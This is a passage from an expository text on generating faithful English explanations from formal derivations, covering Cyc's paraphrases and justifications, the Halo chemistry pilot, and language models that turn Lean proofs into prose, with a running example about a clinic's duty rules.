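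A program can also take implicature into account earlier, when it decides which statements to express. Mellish and Sun, in *Natural Language Directed Inference in the Presentation of Ontologies*, give the example "a student has at least one academic supervisor". The sentence correctly translates its axiom, but a reader will naturally suppose that a student may have more than one supervisor, which is false if another axiom of the ontology limits everyone to one. They let the program combine the two axioms and write that a student has exactly one supervisor, who is an academic.

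One paper lists eight requirements for what a program that turns formulas into sentences should express. *Soundness* requires every statement to follow from the axioms, and *fullness* requires a statement to be complete enough not to support a false implicature. The others include being relevant to the question, staying close to the original axioms, and being simple enough to put into a sentence. The program builds a sequence of formulas, at each step either adding another axiom or replacing the last formula with one that follows from it. It puts each candidate sequence into English, scores the result partly by how far the sentences are from an ideal length, and continues with the best.

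Mellish and Sun illustrate this with the question "What is an electrode?" and a fuel cell ontology of 133 axioms, of which their program keeps 31 as possibly relevant. If four of these are translated directly, the reader learns in separate sentences that an electrode always contains a catalyst, and that it always contains a support and never more than one thing. Few readers would work out that the catalyst and the support must be the same object. The program combines the axioms and writes that an electrode contains exactly one thing, which must be both a catalyst and a support.

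The second text is a much better description. Mellish and Sun tested the system only informally, on examples from three ontologies, and its treatment of fullness covers only statements about number, so it would not correct "some" or "or". The method also has a drawback for proofs. If a derivation uses only the axiom that every student has at least one academic supervisor, a text with "exactly one" adds a premise that the derivation did not use, and an auditor would think that the conclusion depends on the limit of one supervisor. The text would be true and free of the false implicature, but it would not be faithful to the proof. To meet both demands, a text has to keep the premises apart, for instance by stating the axiom used and adding that a separate rule allows only one supervisor.

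### Conditionals and empty cases

The formula A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it can be true even if A has no influence on B. Since the clinic is closed on 17 May (F2), a program can validly infer "Dana is on call on 17 May → the clinic is closed on 17 May." The template turns this into "If Dana is on call on 17 May, the clinic is closed on 17 May." A manager could easily take this to mean that Dana's shift causes the closure, and cancel the shift to keep the clinic open.

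Most people would write "The clinic is closed on 17 May, whether or not Dana is on call." This is clear, but it states F2, which is stronger than the formula the program derived. A sentence exactly as strong as the formula would be "It is not the case that Dana is on call on 17 May and the clinic is open that day." This wording doesn't suggest a cause, but few people would want to read it.

In definitions, mathematicians also write "if" where they mean "if and only if". Informath follows this custom, so its definition of "divisible" has a plain "if". Readers who apply this custom to R2 will wrongly conclude that Dana may sign whenever Dana is on duty.

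Conditionals also lie behind the word "only". "x eats only plants" corresponds to this formula:

```
∀y (Eats(x, y) → Plant(y))
```

Suppose an ontology defines a herbivore as an animal that eats only plants, meaning that for every y, if the animal eats y, then y is a plant. An animal that eats nothing satisfies this definition, because there is no y that could break the rule. Logicians call such a statement *vacuously true*. If the ontology also states that adult mayflies do not eat, a program will correctly infer that they are herbivores. Explaining the inference with "adult mayflies eat only plants" will make readers think of mayflies chewing leaves. "Adult mayflies eat nothing except plants, and may eat nothing at all" is accurate, but it will puzzle anyone who does not know why the second half is there.

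The same thing can happen at the clinic. "Robin countersigned every prescription that Dana signed on 17 May" is true if Dana followed the rules and signed none, but an inspector who reads it would suspect that Dana broke the ban.

People also drop the "only" when they write by hand. Mellish and Sun composed a short description of an ontology to illustrate the kind of text they wanted. The ontology contains the term *perdurant*, which means something that unfolds over time, such as an event. One axiom requires that whatever a perdurant happens at is a time interval. Their description renders this as "A Perdurant can happen at a Time Interval". This omits the restriction and adds a claim about what is possible, which the axiom does not make.

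### Wording the exception and the missing entry

Dana's derivation contains two items that the templates at the start of this section cannot express. The first is R1. The pattern "if A, then B" has two slots, but a default rule has three parts. A generator that handles R1 like any other rule fills the two slots and drops the on-call condition:

> Staff are off duty when their clinic is closed.

This is now a strict rule. It covers a colleague who is on call, and it makes S1 and S2 look certain. Adding "normally" would warn readers that exceptions exist but not tell them what to check. "Unless on call" names the exception, but it has an implicature of its own, because many readers will infer that staff on call are on duty. R1 implies nothing about them. Someone on call might still be off duty under another rule. The sentence grows as each problem is fixed:

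| Version | Words | What a reader may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are off duty when their clinic is closed. | 9 | Thinks that there are no exceptions |
| Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless on call. | 13 | Thinks that staff on call must be on duty |
| Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless the records show that they are on call, in which case this rule does not settle the matter. | 29 | Loses the thread, or skips the end |

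The second item is A1. As before, let E be everything the program holds, together with what follows from it. Two different situations can tempt a generator to write "Dana is not on call":

```
¬OnCall(Dana, 17 May) is in E        the program holds that Dana is not on call
OnCall(Dana, 17 May) is not in E     the program holds nothing that puts Dana on call
```

The sentence "Dana is not on call" is correct only if the formula means that Dana is off call. A1 means only that there is no record of Dana being on call, so a generator with a single template for "not" will get A1 wrong. It needs a separate template for missing information, such as "There is no record that Dana is on call", which is nine words instead of five.

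A reader may take even this wording as a hint that Dana really is on call, because people often mention a missing record when they suspect that something is wrong. "The program looked for an on-call entry for Dana on 17 May and found none" makes the search sound routine, but it is even longer.

If a generator treated every sentence this way, the text would be unreadable. Meteer and Shaked's handling of Diego Garcia suggests a better policy of adding words only where the program has identified a problem. Dana's derivation already marks R1 as a default and A1 as something that nobody has recorded. F1, F2 and R2 have no such mark and can stay short. If a generator discards these marks before it chooses the words, it cannot determine which sentences need to be longer.

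## How Cyc paraphrases its assertions and justifications

Cyc stores marks of this kind with every assertion, so it is a good system for checking whether readers see them.

Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, in 1984 to give software the everyday knowledge that people rely on but seldom write down, for instance that people who die stay dead. Since no book spelled it out, his team entered it by hand. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) estimate that the work took about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of stored statements, which Cyc's developers call *assertions*. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, writes them in CycL, a formal language that extends ordinary predicate logic with default rules, statements about other statements, and statements about what people believe or want.

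Cycorp's *Glossary* defines an assertion as including a CycL sentence, a *truth value* and a *microtheory*. The truth value indicates whether the sentence is true or false and whether it has exceptions. The microtheory is the context in which the sentence holds. English sentences usually leave the truth value and microtheory unstated, so a paraphrase has to add words for them or leave the reader to guess.

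### From a formula to an English sentence

Cyc writes English with a lexicon, which links words to concepts, and a stock of templates, which arrange the words. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, counted over 20,000 single words, 40,000 phrases and more than 100,000 proper names in the lexicon. Their entries for "tree" include these two:

```
(denotation Tree-TheWord CountNoun 1 Tree-ThePlant)
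(singular Tree-TheWord "tree")
```

The first line links the word, used as a noun in sense 1, to the concept of the plant, and the second gives the word's singular form. CycL represents words and concepts separately because a word can have several meanings. A family tree, for example, would need its own concept, linked to the same word. The two concepts are distinct in CycL, but both are rendered in English as "tree", so a reader can distinguish them only from the rest of the sentence.

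Panton and colleagues also print the template for hasDiet, a relation between a kind of animal and a kind of food. For the formula (hasDiet Termite Wood) it works like this:

| Part of the template | Result |
|---|---|
| An indefinite noun phrase for the first term | Termites |
| The adverb form of "typical" | typically |
| The form of "eat" that fits the subject | eat |
| An indefinite noun phrase for the second term | wood |

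The output is "Termites typically eat wood." The template refers to the lexicon entry for "eat," so Cyc can print "eat" or "eats" to match the subject.

The sentence is good English, but a reader can't recover the formula from it. CycL also has a concept for eating events, and somebody could use it to state that most termites eat some wood at some time. That formula would naturally produce the same sentence. The two formulas differ in meaning, because an animal can often eat something that isn't its diet, as a dog might with socks.

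### Terse or precise

Cyc can paraphrase at two levels. Panton and colleagues describe one as "terse but potentially ambiguous" and the other as more precise, but potentially "wordy and stilted". They don't print any assertion at both levels, but Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, a company brochure from 2021, comes close. It gives one principle of fluid flow in CycL (with a spelling slip corrected here):

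```
(causes FluidFlow-Translation Pipe-GenericConduit
   (DecreaseOnSlotFn diameterOfObject) conveyor-stationary
   (IncreaseOnSlotFn fluidPressure) objectMoving upstreamFrom)
```

The seven terms after "causes" name the kind of event, the kind of object it happens in, the change, the thing that changes, the effect, the thing affected, and where the effect occurs. In Cycorp's careful English version, narrowing a pipe-like object raises the pressure of the fluid flowing through it at every point upstream of the narrowing. Elsewhere in the brochure, Cycorp gives a shorter version, "Restricting flow in a fluid conduit increases pressure upstream of the restriction."

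People at Cycorp, rather than Cyc, may have written both sentences, but the pair still shows how a short paraphrase can mislead. The formula is about a reduction in diameter, while the short sentence also covers a filter that clogs without narrowing the pipe. An engineer who read only the short sentence would expect Cyc to predict the rise in pressure behind the filter, which it could not do from this formula alone. The careful sentence is more than twice as long.

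Panton and colleagues choose the level of paraphrase for each application rather than for each sentence. An application that needs terse text would then get it throughout, including for the few assertions where the short wording misleads. Meteer and Shaked's program for the naval database did better here because it added words only to names it had found to be ambiguous.

### What the sentence can lose

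The table below shows how "Termites typically eat wood" might read if it included more of the assertion. Only the top sentence is Cyc's output. The others are illustrations, with an invented context and opposing argument.

| Included in the text | Text |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | Termites typically eat wood. |
| Truth value: default true | Termites typically eat wood, unless there is evidence to the contrary. |
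| Truth value: monotonically true | Termites typically eat wood, and there are no exceptions to this at present. |
| Microtheory | In the wild, termites typically eat wood. |
| Opposing argument | Termites typically eat wood. The fact that some species live on soil counts against this, but not enough to overturn it. |

Panton and colleagues list five truth values: monotonically true, default true, unknown, default false and monotonically false. A default-true assertion, such as the clinic's rule R1, holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. A monotonically true assertion holds in every case. Cycorp's later glossary has four values, which combine true or false with the presence or absence of exceptions, and has no separate value for "unknown". It also weakens the strongest value slightly by describing it as "currently exceptionless", which leaves room for someone to add an exception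 later.

The word "typically" in the termite sentence comes from the template used for every hasDiet assertion, so it would appear even if the assertion were monotonically true. It can therefore be mistaken for a sign that the assertion is only a default. In the monotonic case, the two parts of the sentence in the third row seem contradictory but are consistent, because "typically" is about termites and "no exceptions" is about the claim as a whole.

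Templates for other relations may contain no such word. One of Panton and colleagues' examples of a default is "Dogs have four legs". Almost everyone who reads it will allow for dogs that have lost a leg, so leaving out the truth value is harmless because readers can reconstruct it. Leaving it out would be harmful for "Staff of a closed clinic are off duty", because an outsider can't tell whether the clinic makes exceptions. Cycorp's own engineers are partly protected because the Cyc browser, their tool for inspecting the knowledge base, puts a yellow ball beside assertions that are default true and a white one beside those that are monotonically true. These markers are lost when someone copies only the English into a report.

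Whether Dana is on call on 17 May is "unknown" in this sense, so the value needs separate wording, as A1 does. Lenat and Marcus include among the requirements for a trustworthy system that it handle the difference between failing to conclude P and concluding that P is false.

A microtheory in Cyc groups assertions that share background assumptions. These assertions must be consistent with each other, but they can contradict the rest of the knowledge base. Panton and colleagues give the example of a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires don't exist. The first statement is true in fiction and the second in the real world. One microtheory, for normal physical conditions, contains "Fluorine is a gas". The assumptions about temperature and pressure apply to the whole microtheory, so Cyc's developers don't repeat them in each assertion.

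Cyc saves effort by keeping assumptions in a sentence's context instead of in the sentence itself, but this means that a paraphrase of the sentence alone always omits them. For example, "fluorine is a gas" is true at normal temperatures, where most readers are, but a technician who cools fluorine to −200 °C will find a liquid. Lenat and Marcus counted about 10,000 named contexts in Cyc, covering places, periods, activities and the beliefs of particular people, so a reader can't be assumed to be in the right one.

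Contexts cause more trouble when an argument draws on several. Lenat and Marcus regard this as one of Cyc's most important questions: if P is true in one context and "P implies Q" in another, in which contexts is it reasonable to expect Q? Suppose that Dana works at two clinics and that R2, the ban on signing while off duty, is a house rule of the clinic that closes on 17 May. "Under this clinic's rules, Dana must not sign prescriptions on 17 May" states the context. If the sentence omits "Under this clinic's rules", a pharmacist may refuse a prescription that Dana properly signed at the other clinic.

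Because most assertions have exceptions, Cyc often finds arguments on both sides of a question. It collects those it can find and applies further rules to choose between them. One rule ranks a monotonic conclusion above a default one, other things being equal, and another ranks specific arguments above general ones. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque, Cyc chooses Basque for Fred because the argument about Vitoria is more specific.

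A text could give just the winning argument:

> Fred mainly speaks Basque at home, because he lives in Vitoria and most people there do.

Or it could include the loser (both texts are illustrations):

> Fred probably speaks Basque at home. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish, but he lives in Vitoria, where most people mainly speak Basque, and Cyc gives more weight to the more specific fact.

A reader of the short text who knows the claim about Vitoria is wrong will expect Cyc to have no answer once somebody corrects it. In fact, Cyc's answer would change to Spanish. Besides omitting this, the short text makes the conclusion look uncontested, which overstates its strength.

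### What a justification contains

Cycorp's glossary defines a *justification* as a list of supports that show why an inference returned an answer. This definition covers only the arguments for that answer, although Lenat and Marcus claim that Cyc keeps a complete trace for every argument, for or against. Each step has its own English paraphrase, and additional rules join the paraphrases into what Lenat and Marcus call a "somewhat stilted but readable English paragraph".

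They illustrate such an argument with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six rules connect the scene to the answer:

1. People love their children.
2. You are happy to find out that someone you love has achieved something significant.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking a first step is a significant achievement.
5. If you see an event, you know who is doing what.
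6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

The derivation starts by supposing that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus then explain it in direct order, saying that your daughters are your children and you love your children, so you love your daughters, and so on. Huang's programs also make this change from refutation to direct proof, and it loses nothing a reader would want.

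The explanation doesn't, however, show how the exceptions add up. Lenat and Marcus call the logic completely sound and the conclusion extremely likely, since the rules are only usually true. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six holds 95 per cent of the time and that they fail independently. Then all six hold together in

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74
```

of cases. With rules that hold 99 per cent of the time, the figure is 94 per cent for six rules but only 37 per cent for a hundred. The person might be smiling for some other reason, so these are not the chances that the conclusion is true. They are the chances that the argument supports it. Cyc does not do this sum, and a paragraph with "usually" in every sentence would not do it for the reader either. Lenat and Marcus themselves warn that long chains of rules that are only usually true can lead to errors.

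Some justifications also have fewer steps than the reasoning they represent. Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners because a general theorem prover was too slow. Lenat noted that over a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached the general prover, and that Cycorp had switched it off about a decade earlier. One of the specialised reasoners handles relations such as location. A general prover might follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and onwards, to check that Austin is in the Milky Way. The specialised reasoner has worked out all such consequences in advance and looks up the answer in one step.

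According to Cyc's glossary, each support in a justification is either an assertion or an *HL support*, where HL stands for "heuristic level", the level at which Cyc stores knowledge and carries out inference. An HL support packages justifications that are "impractical or impossible to manifest", and a single one may represent thousands or millions of them. Cycorp guarantees that some HL supports, but not all, lead back to stored assertions. This qualifies the claim of a complete, step-by-step trace. When Cyc looks an answer up, the trace may be a complete record of what the program did and still not contain the chain that makes the answer true. If Cyc then works out a chain for a reader, it is a new proof of the same conclusion, like the independently generated proofs that Chalupsky and Russ describe.

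In Dana's derivation, the same question arises at A1, the absence of an on-call entry. An absence is not an assertion, so by the glossary's definitions it could appear in a justification only inside an HL support. If Cyc checked for exceptions and found none, but listed only the assertions it had used, the paragraph would include the closure and R1 but not the check.

### The Halo pilot

Another problem with complete justifications is that people may not be able to read them. Vulcan, an American company, funded an experiment in the early 2000s that tested this. It wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. For the pilot stage, it hired three teams, one led by the research institute SRI International, one from the German firm Ontoprise, and one from Cycorp. Each had four months to turn 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into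 formal knowledge.

The systems then took an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement tests that American school pupils take for college credit. Fifty were multiple choice and the rest needed longer answers. The teams first translated the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that no translation added or dropped information. Three chemistry professors marked every paper. Each of the 168 separately marked parts, including the multiple-choice questions, was worth up to one point for the answer and up to one for the written justification.

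The teams produced their English in different ways:

| Team | Source of the English |
|---|---|
| SRI | For each rule, engineers wrote an opening text, a closing text, and a list of the facts to explain in between |
| Ontoprise | A second program run went over the log of the first and filled in text that engineers had written for the important rules |
| Cycorp | Cyc's general templates could put any step into English, and filters removed some of the steps |

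All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors' marks for correctness were above 40 per cent, about the average for human candidates. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp. Cycorp lost points on the multiple-choice questions partly because its system sometimes failed to rule out all the wrong options and returned several letters. Cycorp did slightly better than the others on the detailed quantitative questions.

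Marks for the justifications were lower throughout and varied much more from one professor to another. On the multiple-choice questions, all three professors thought SRI's justifications were the best and Cycorp's the hardest to understand. Cyc produced an explanation for every question it answered correctly, and the professors rarely found a mistake in one. But some explanations ran to more than 16 pages, repeating arguments and spelling out every step of the arithmetic. The professors complained that correct calculations were buried and that the text lacked focus.

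Vulcan and the three teams wrote up the pilot together in 2004, so Cycorp's staff helped explain its low marks. They attributed the marks to long, clumsy English and to trivial steps that hid the important chemistry, and they observed that the professors seemed to value conciseness above correctness and completeness. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot can't establish it. The professors were applying the standards of a school examination, which rewards a setup, a substitution and a result. No one asked them whether a text matched the derivation beneath it, and there was no agreed way to mark explanations of a kind no pupil would write.

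The better-liked texts were not necessarily more faithful, either. One published sample from Ontoprise answers a question that gives an acid's concentration (0.2) and pH (3) and asks for its *acid-dissociation constant*, a measure of the acid's strength. The program's log lists both numbers as inputs. The text first calculates the constant as 0.0010 × 0.0010 / 0.2, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁶. It then introduces the formula that connects pH with the concentration of hydrogen ions and ends with "Thus we get the pH-value, ph = 3". A chemist will see that the 0.0010 was calculated from the pH given in the question, but a student could easily believe that the program had derived the pH. An engineer had probably written the closing sentence for cases in which the pH was the result.

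### Who chooses the steps

Cycorp concluded from the pilot that Cyc needed much better filtering. In 2005 Cyc's developers described a more selective display. Cyc kept a record in memory of the facts, rules and calculations used in successful proofs, and reasoned about those proofs to find the best way to present them. It linked facts to outside sources where it could.

In its 2021 brochure, Cycorp claims that Cyc almost instantly turns arguments of up to 1,000 steps into understandable English by "selecting the few key steps worth communicating to that user". Users can then ask for more detail on any step, and again on the steps beneath it. The brochure includes no test of this claim and doesn't define a key step.

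In SRI's system, an engineer decided in advance, rule by rule, which supporting facts the text would explain, and another engineer can read that list and disagree with it. In Cyc, software selects which steps to show, and does so separately for each argument and each user. Cycorp's staff write the selection rules, but possibly nobody has looked at the particular steps a given reader sees. Lenat and Marcus want explanations to take account of what the user already knows "or is inferred to have" known. If that inference is wrong, the explanation may omit a premise the user needs, and the user can't tell this omission from a harmless one.

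For Dana, a display of this kind might work as follows. The wording is an illustration:

```
At first:         Dana must not sign prescriptions on 17 May,
                  because Dana is off duty that day.

After one click:  The clinic is closed on 17 May, and staff of a
                  closed clinic are off duty by default.

After two:        The exception is staff on call. There is no
                  on-call entry for Dana.
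```

A reader who never clicks for more detail learns the conclusion and a correct reason for it, but misses the one point where the conclusion could fail. As with P.rex's dialogue, the short version gives the reader no reason to ask for more.

Larger arguments make this worse. Suppose a 1,000-step argument combines two statements at every step and branches evenly. It then has about ten levels and about 1,000 starting points. A reader who follows one branch to the bottom opens ten steps and sees two of those starting points. To see all of them, the reader would have to open every step, and the text would be as long as the ones the professors disliked.

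It would help if Cyc ranked steps by how easily they might fail as well as by how much they explain, so that conjectures, changes of context and defaults with known exceptions appeared first. Dana would then see the missing on-call entry on the first screen, in seven more words. It is less clear how to display an argument that contains 300 defaults, but Cyc could at least give their number and list those for which it had found an opposing argument.

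The 2005 tools did handle one kind of weak point openly. When Cyc could not deduce an answer, it filled the gaps in the argument with plausible conjectures (*abduction*) and presented the answer as provisional. The user could confirm or deny each conjecture within the explanation. This is safer than WhyNot's question marks, which a reader can overlook, because the reader has to decide whether to accept the doubtful premise.

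Asking users to confirm Cyc's conjectures also creates a new risk. Suppose Cyc conjectures that Dana is on leave, and a busy manager clicks to confirm it because it sounds right. If Cyc stores the answer as an ordinary assertion, later explanations will present Dana's leave as a fact that came from a person, when the manager only agreed with the program. According to Cycorp's glossary, Cyc records which user or application entered an assertion and when. That would help, but an explanation would also need to mention that Cyc had suggested the assertion.

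### The case for trusting the trace

A physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer, and it gave a convincing reference to a nonexistent article in a real journal. Lenat and Marcus use this case to contrast ChatGPT with Cyc. They think a user who keeps asking Cyc "why?" should reach more and more basic knowledge, and finally first principles and given facts, each with a known source. Lenat led the Cyc project and Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models, so neither is neutral, but their argument is serious because an auditor can compare text built from a stored derivation with the derivation itself, which exists even if the English is poor.

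The sources matter as much as the steps, since checking the logic would not expose a mistyped closing date in F2. Panton and colleagues describe summaries of facts in which Cyc stores both the document a fact came from and who interpreted it. An auditor can therefore check the document for misprints and the interpretation for misreadings. According to the brochure, users who disagree with Cyc can supply their own knowledge, which overrides Cyc's in that context.

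Cycorp goes further in the brochure, claiming that end users can "audit, and therefore trust" the system. That follows only if users carry out the audit and find nothing wrong. Users who read four of 1,000 available steps have not audited the proof, though knowing they could open the rest may reassure them. Some of the detail may also be unavailable when an HL support doesn't lead back to stored assertions. In the Halo pilot, three professors of the subject read Cyc's full explanations with some care and struggled to follow them.

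Lenat and Marcus also report a project by Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic that doesn't depend on anyone reading a trace to the end. The project used databases that linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases. Statistics produced many such links, but most were noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. In one chain, a mutation lay next to a gene whose protein could speed up a reaction that, some ten steps later, interfered with the normal breakdown of bone and led to early osteoporosis. These chains are what Wick calls world explanations, because they don't describe how anybody found the links.

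Cyc's chains of reasoning usually implied other things that researchers could check. The osteoporosis chain implied that the patient would also have a slightly raised level of active vitamin D, which the patient database could confirm or refute. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of these predictions were correct. A correct prediction would not prove every step, since another chain might imply the same thing, but an incorrect one would show that some step was false or that the patient was an exception to it. A doctor could run this check without reading any of Cyc's English except the prediction.

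## Language models as writers of proof text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. It can put a formal proof into fluent English without anyone first writing templates or a grammar, so many researchers now use language models for the work that PROVERB, Cyc and Informath do with rules. But the model also draws on everything else it has learned, so it may write things that the proof doesn't contain.

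Most recent work starts from Lean, a *proof assistant* in which people or programs write formal proofs and a small trusted core checks them. As in Nuprl, one proves a theorem by calling tactics. Each tactic changes the *proof state*, which consists of the known facts and the goal still to prove. Lean's users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

### A template for each step, a model for the words

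Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, combine rules with a model. One of their examples is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, where "x is even" means that x = r + r for some number r. Slightly shortened, the Lean proof is:

```
intro ⟨⟨r1, h1⟩, ⟨r2, h2⟩⟩               a = r1 + r1 and b = r2 + r2
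have : a + b = (r1 + r2) + (r1 + r2)     announce an intermediate goal
    rw [...]                             regroup the right-hand side
    rw [h1, h2]                          replace a and b
    rw [...]                             regroup again
exact ⟨r1 + r2, this⟩                    r1 + r2 is the number required
```

For each tactic, the system records the theorems it uses and the proof state before and after it. A rule then picks a template, and the model only fills in the slots. For `rw`, which rewrites a formula, the choice of template depends on whether the tactic changes the goal or a known fact, and on whether it uses library theorems or local assumptions. The template for the middle `rw` is "By using [assumptions], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]."

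Most readers won't recognize the names of library theorems, such as Nat.add_comm. Hattori and colleagues therefore had the model describe every theorem and definition in Lean and Mathlib in advance. It began with the files that depend on no others, so it could use the descriptions of basic concepts when describing the concepts that build on them. When a step cites a theorem, the system gives the model the stored description.

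This produces at least one sentence for every tactic, which is far too much text. The system arranges the sentences in a tree, with the steps that prove an intermediate goal below the step that announces it. The model summarizes from the bottom up. Here it condenses the three `rw` sentences into a short proof of the intermediate goal, then combines that proof with the other sentences. Hattori and colleagues compare the repeated summaries to a sieve that filters out trivial details.

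They tested the method on 17 proofs from a Japanese undergraduate calculus textbook, which they formalized by hand, keeping the structure of the originals. With 21 lemmas that these proofs use, this gave 1,242 steps. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, put each step into words with and without the templates and with and without the library. The first author then gave every result one of five labels:

| Setup | Correct | Wrong content | Too little information | Superfluous content | Lean code left in |
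|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and library | 89.05% | 5.15% | 1.50% | 3.87% | 0.40% |
| Templates only | 83.09% | 8.05% | 4.51% | 3.46% | 0.89% |
| Library only | 53.95% | 2.50% | 18.80% | 24.40% | 0.40% |
| Neither | 53.22% | 3.54% | 18.44% | 24.48% | 0.32% |

The model left out necessary information about twelve times as often without templates, but it included wrong content twice as often with them. Hattrori and colleagues explain that the model mentioned fewer variables, assumptions and theorems when it wrote freely, so it had fewer chances to get one wrong. The omission rates are probably somewhat too low, because the rater looked for wrong content before missing content and gave each step only one label. The rater could also recognise the template sentences by their form, which may have influenced the labels.

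For the finished proofs, they listed 108 key points in the textbook versions, such as variables introduced, intermediate results, the method of proof and theorems cited. The generated texts captured 87 of these fully and 11 partly. The other 10 were left out or handled with incorrect reasoning. Counting each partly captured point as half gives the reported score of 86 per cent.

This score measures how much of the textbook proof survives and does not count anything the model adds. When the model summarized all the steps at once instead of working up the tree, the score fell only to 83 per cent, but four of the 17 texts contained reasoning absent from the original, serious logical inconsistencies, or both. Hattrori and colleagues found no serious deviations in the texts the model built up in stages, which they attribute to the model handling less material at a time.

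One of the single-pass texts proves that the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers is 0. It ends by combining two inequalities, one of which it calls a "prior conclusion" although no earlier sentence states it. The omission is harmless because the text has already shown that 0 is a lower bound, and the greatest lower bound can't be smaller than 0.

### Errors that a template cannot make

Templates control the wording of each step, but the model writes the summaries freely. Hattrori and colleagues print several summaries of proofs from outside the textbook, and these contain the kinds of errors that a fixed sentence pattern would have prevented.

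One is a proof of Heron's formula, which gives the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides, a, b and c. The Lean proof contains this line:

```
have ab2_nonneg : 0 ≤ 2 * a * b := by positivity
```

The tactic `positivity` automatically proves that an expression is positive or at least nonnegative. Here, 2ab is nonnegative because a and b are lengths. According to the generated text, however, it is nonnegative "since it appears multiplied by sin γ", where γ is one of the triangle's angles. That doesn't follow, since one can also multiply a negative number by sin γ. A template would have produced something like "An automatic check confirms that 2ab is at least 0", which is dull but true. The text also mixes up which corners the sides a and b lie opposite, but this is harmless because Heron's formula treats all three sides alike.

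An added statement can be true and still mislead. One summary describes the proof of a 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about a function f with values between −1 and 1. The Lean proof defines k as the least upper bound of |f|. The summary adds that k is at most 1, which is true, but the Lean proof never states or uses this. The argument works for any bounded function, so a reader who sees "at most 1" may wrongly think that the number 1 matters.

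A model can also smooth over a gap. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a user leave a statement unproved for the time being. Lean then accepts the rest of the proof but gives a warning. Here is a file about Dana with such a gap:

```
theorem ban (R2 : ∀ x d, OffDuty x d → ¬ MaySign x d)
    (F1 : WorksAt Dana Clinic) (F2 : Closed Clinic May17) :
    ¬ MaySign Dana May17 := by
  have S1 : OffDuty Dana May17 := sorry
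  exact R2 Dana May17 S1
```

A template for `sorry` would print "The file does not prove that Dana is off duty on 17 May." A model that has been told to write a readable proof could produce this instead (the wording is an illustration):

> Dana works at the clinic, which is closed on 17 May, so Dana is off duty that day. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so Dana must not sign any.

The first sentence of this apparently finished proof relies on a rule about closed clinics that appears nowhere in the file. Readers are unlikely to notice the omission because the rule is usually true.

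Rewording can also drop a hedge, and summarizing in stages makes the loss permanent. Suppose the model first condenses the support for S1 into "Dana is off duty on 17 May because the clinic is closed." In the next round it receives only this sentence and R2, and concludes that Dana must not sign that day. The second summary is faithful to its input, but the model can no longer restore the on-call entry that the first one left out.

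The text for a Mathlib theorem contains a similar distortion. A *closed ball* is the set of points at a distance of at most r from a centre, and an *open ball* is the set of points at a distance of less than r. The Lean theorem states that the interior of a closed ball, meaning the points with some room around them inside it, is the open ball with the same centre and radius. It requires that r is not 0, and its proof multiplies differences between points by numbers, so the points have to be vectors. The text drops both conditions and asserts the theorem for every radius in any metric space.

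That version is false. In the integers with their usual distance, the closed ball of radius 1 around 0 contains −1, 0 and 1. All three are interior points, because no other integer lies within ½ of any of them. The open ball contains only 0. The reader therefore gets a false statement instead of the true theorem that Lean checked.

### A writer, a judge and a tutor

A second model can look for such errors. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. Training and testing it required many theorems and proofs in both prose and formal language, but the team's roughly 58,800 formal files came without prose.

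Jana and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write the prose, with instructions to build the necessary definitions into the text, follow the structure of the proof, and write so that a reader could reconstruct the formal version. They chose a different model, CriticLeanGPT, to compare each text with its formal source, so that the writer and the judge would not share blind spots. Claude revised each text until CriticLeanGPT accepted it, and people reviewed the files that never passed.

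The judge was trained to compare Lean formalizations with theorems in prose, but about two thirds of the files are in Mizar, an older proof system with its own language and library. Jana and colleagues also acknowledge that no reliable check exists for whether a formal *proof* matches a proof in prose, so they left proof faithfulness out of their own scoring. Such a judge would have a good chance of detecting the missing condition on r in the theorem about balls. It could easily miss the invented reason in Heron's formula, because the theorem there is correct and the fault is in the proof.

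The main experiment indirectly supports the accuracy of the theorem statements. Systems translated the prose versions of 700 Mizar theorems into Lean, and two models compared each result with both the prose and the Mizar original. The best system passed on about 80 per cent of the full test set, which also includes 71 theorems from a textbook. If a Lean theorem matches both the prose and the original, the prose must match the original too, so the writer probably preserved the statement in roughly four cases out of five or more. Some of the remaining failures will be errors in the translation to Lean. This evidence depends on the two models' comparisons, and one of those models, Opus 4.8, had also written the prose.

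The proofs are much harder to compare. Depending on the field, the typical Mizar proof in the test set has 360 to 685 lines, while the typical prose proof has 36 sentences, so each sentence covers roughly ten to nineteen lines. A judge will find missing steps in every prose proof and has to work out which ones a reader could fill in.

*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a tutoring system that uses informalization on a much smaller scale, one step at a time. A student writes a proof in English, a language model translates it into Lean step by step, and Lean checks it. If a step is wrong, the system searches for a Lean tactic that leads to a complete proof, and a model turns this tactic into advice on what to do next.

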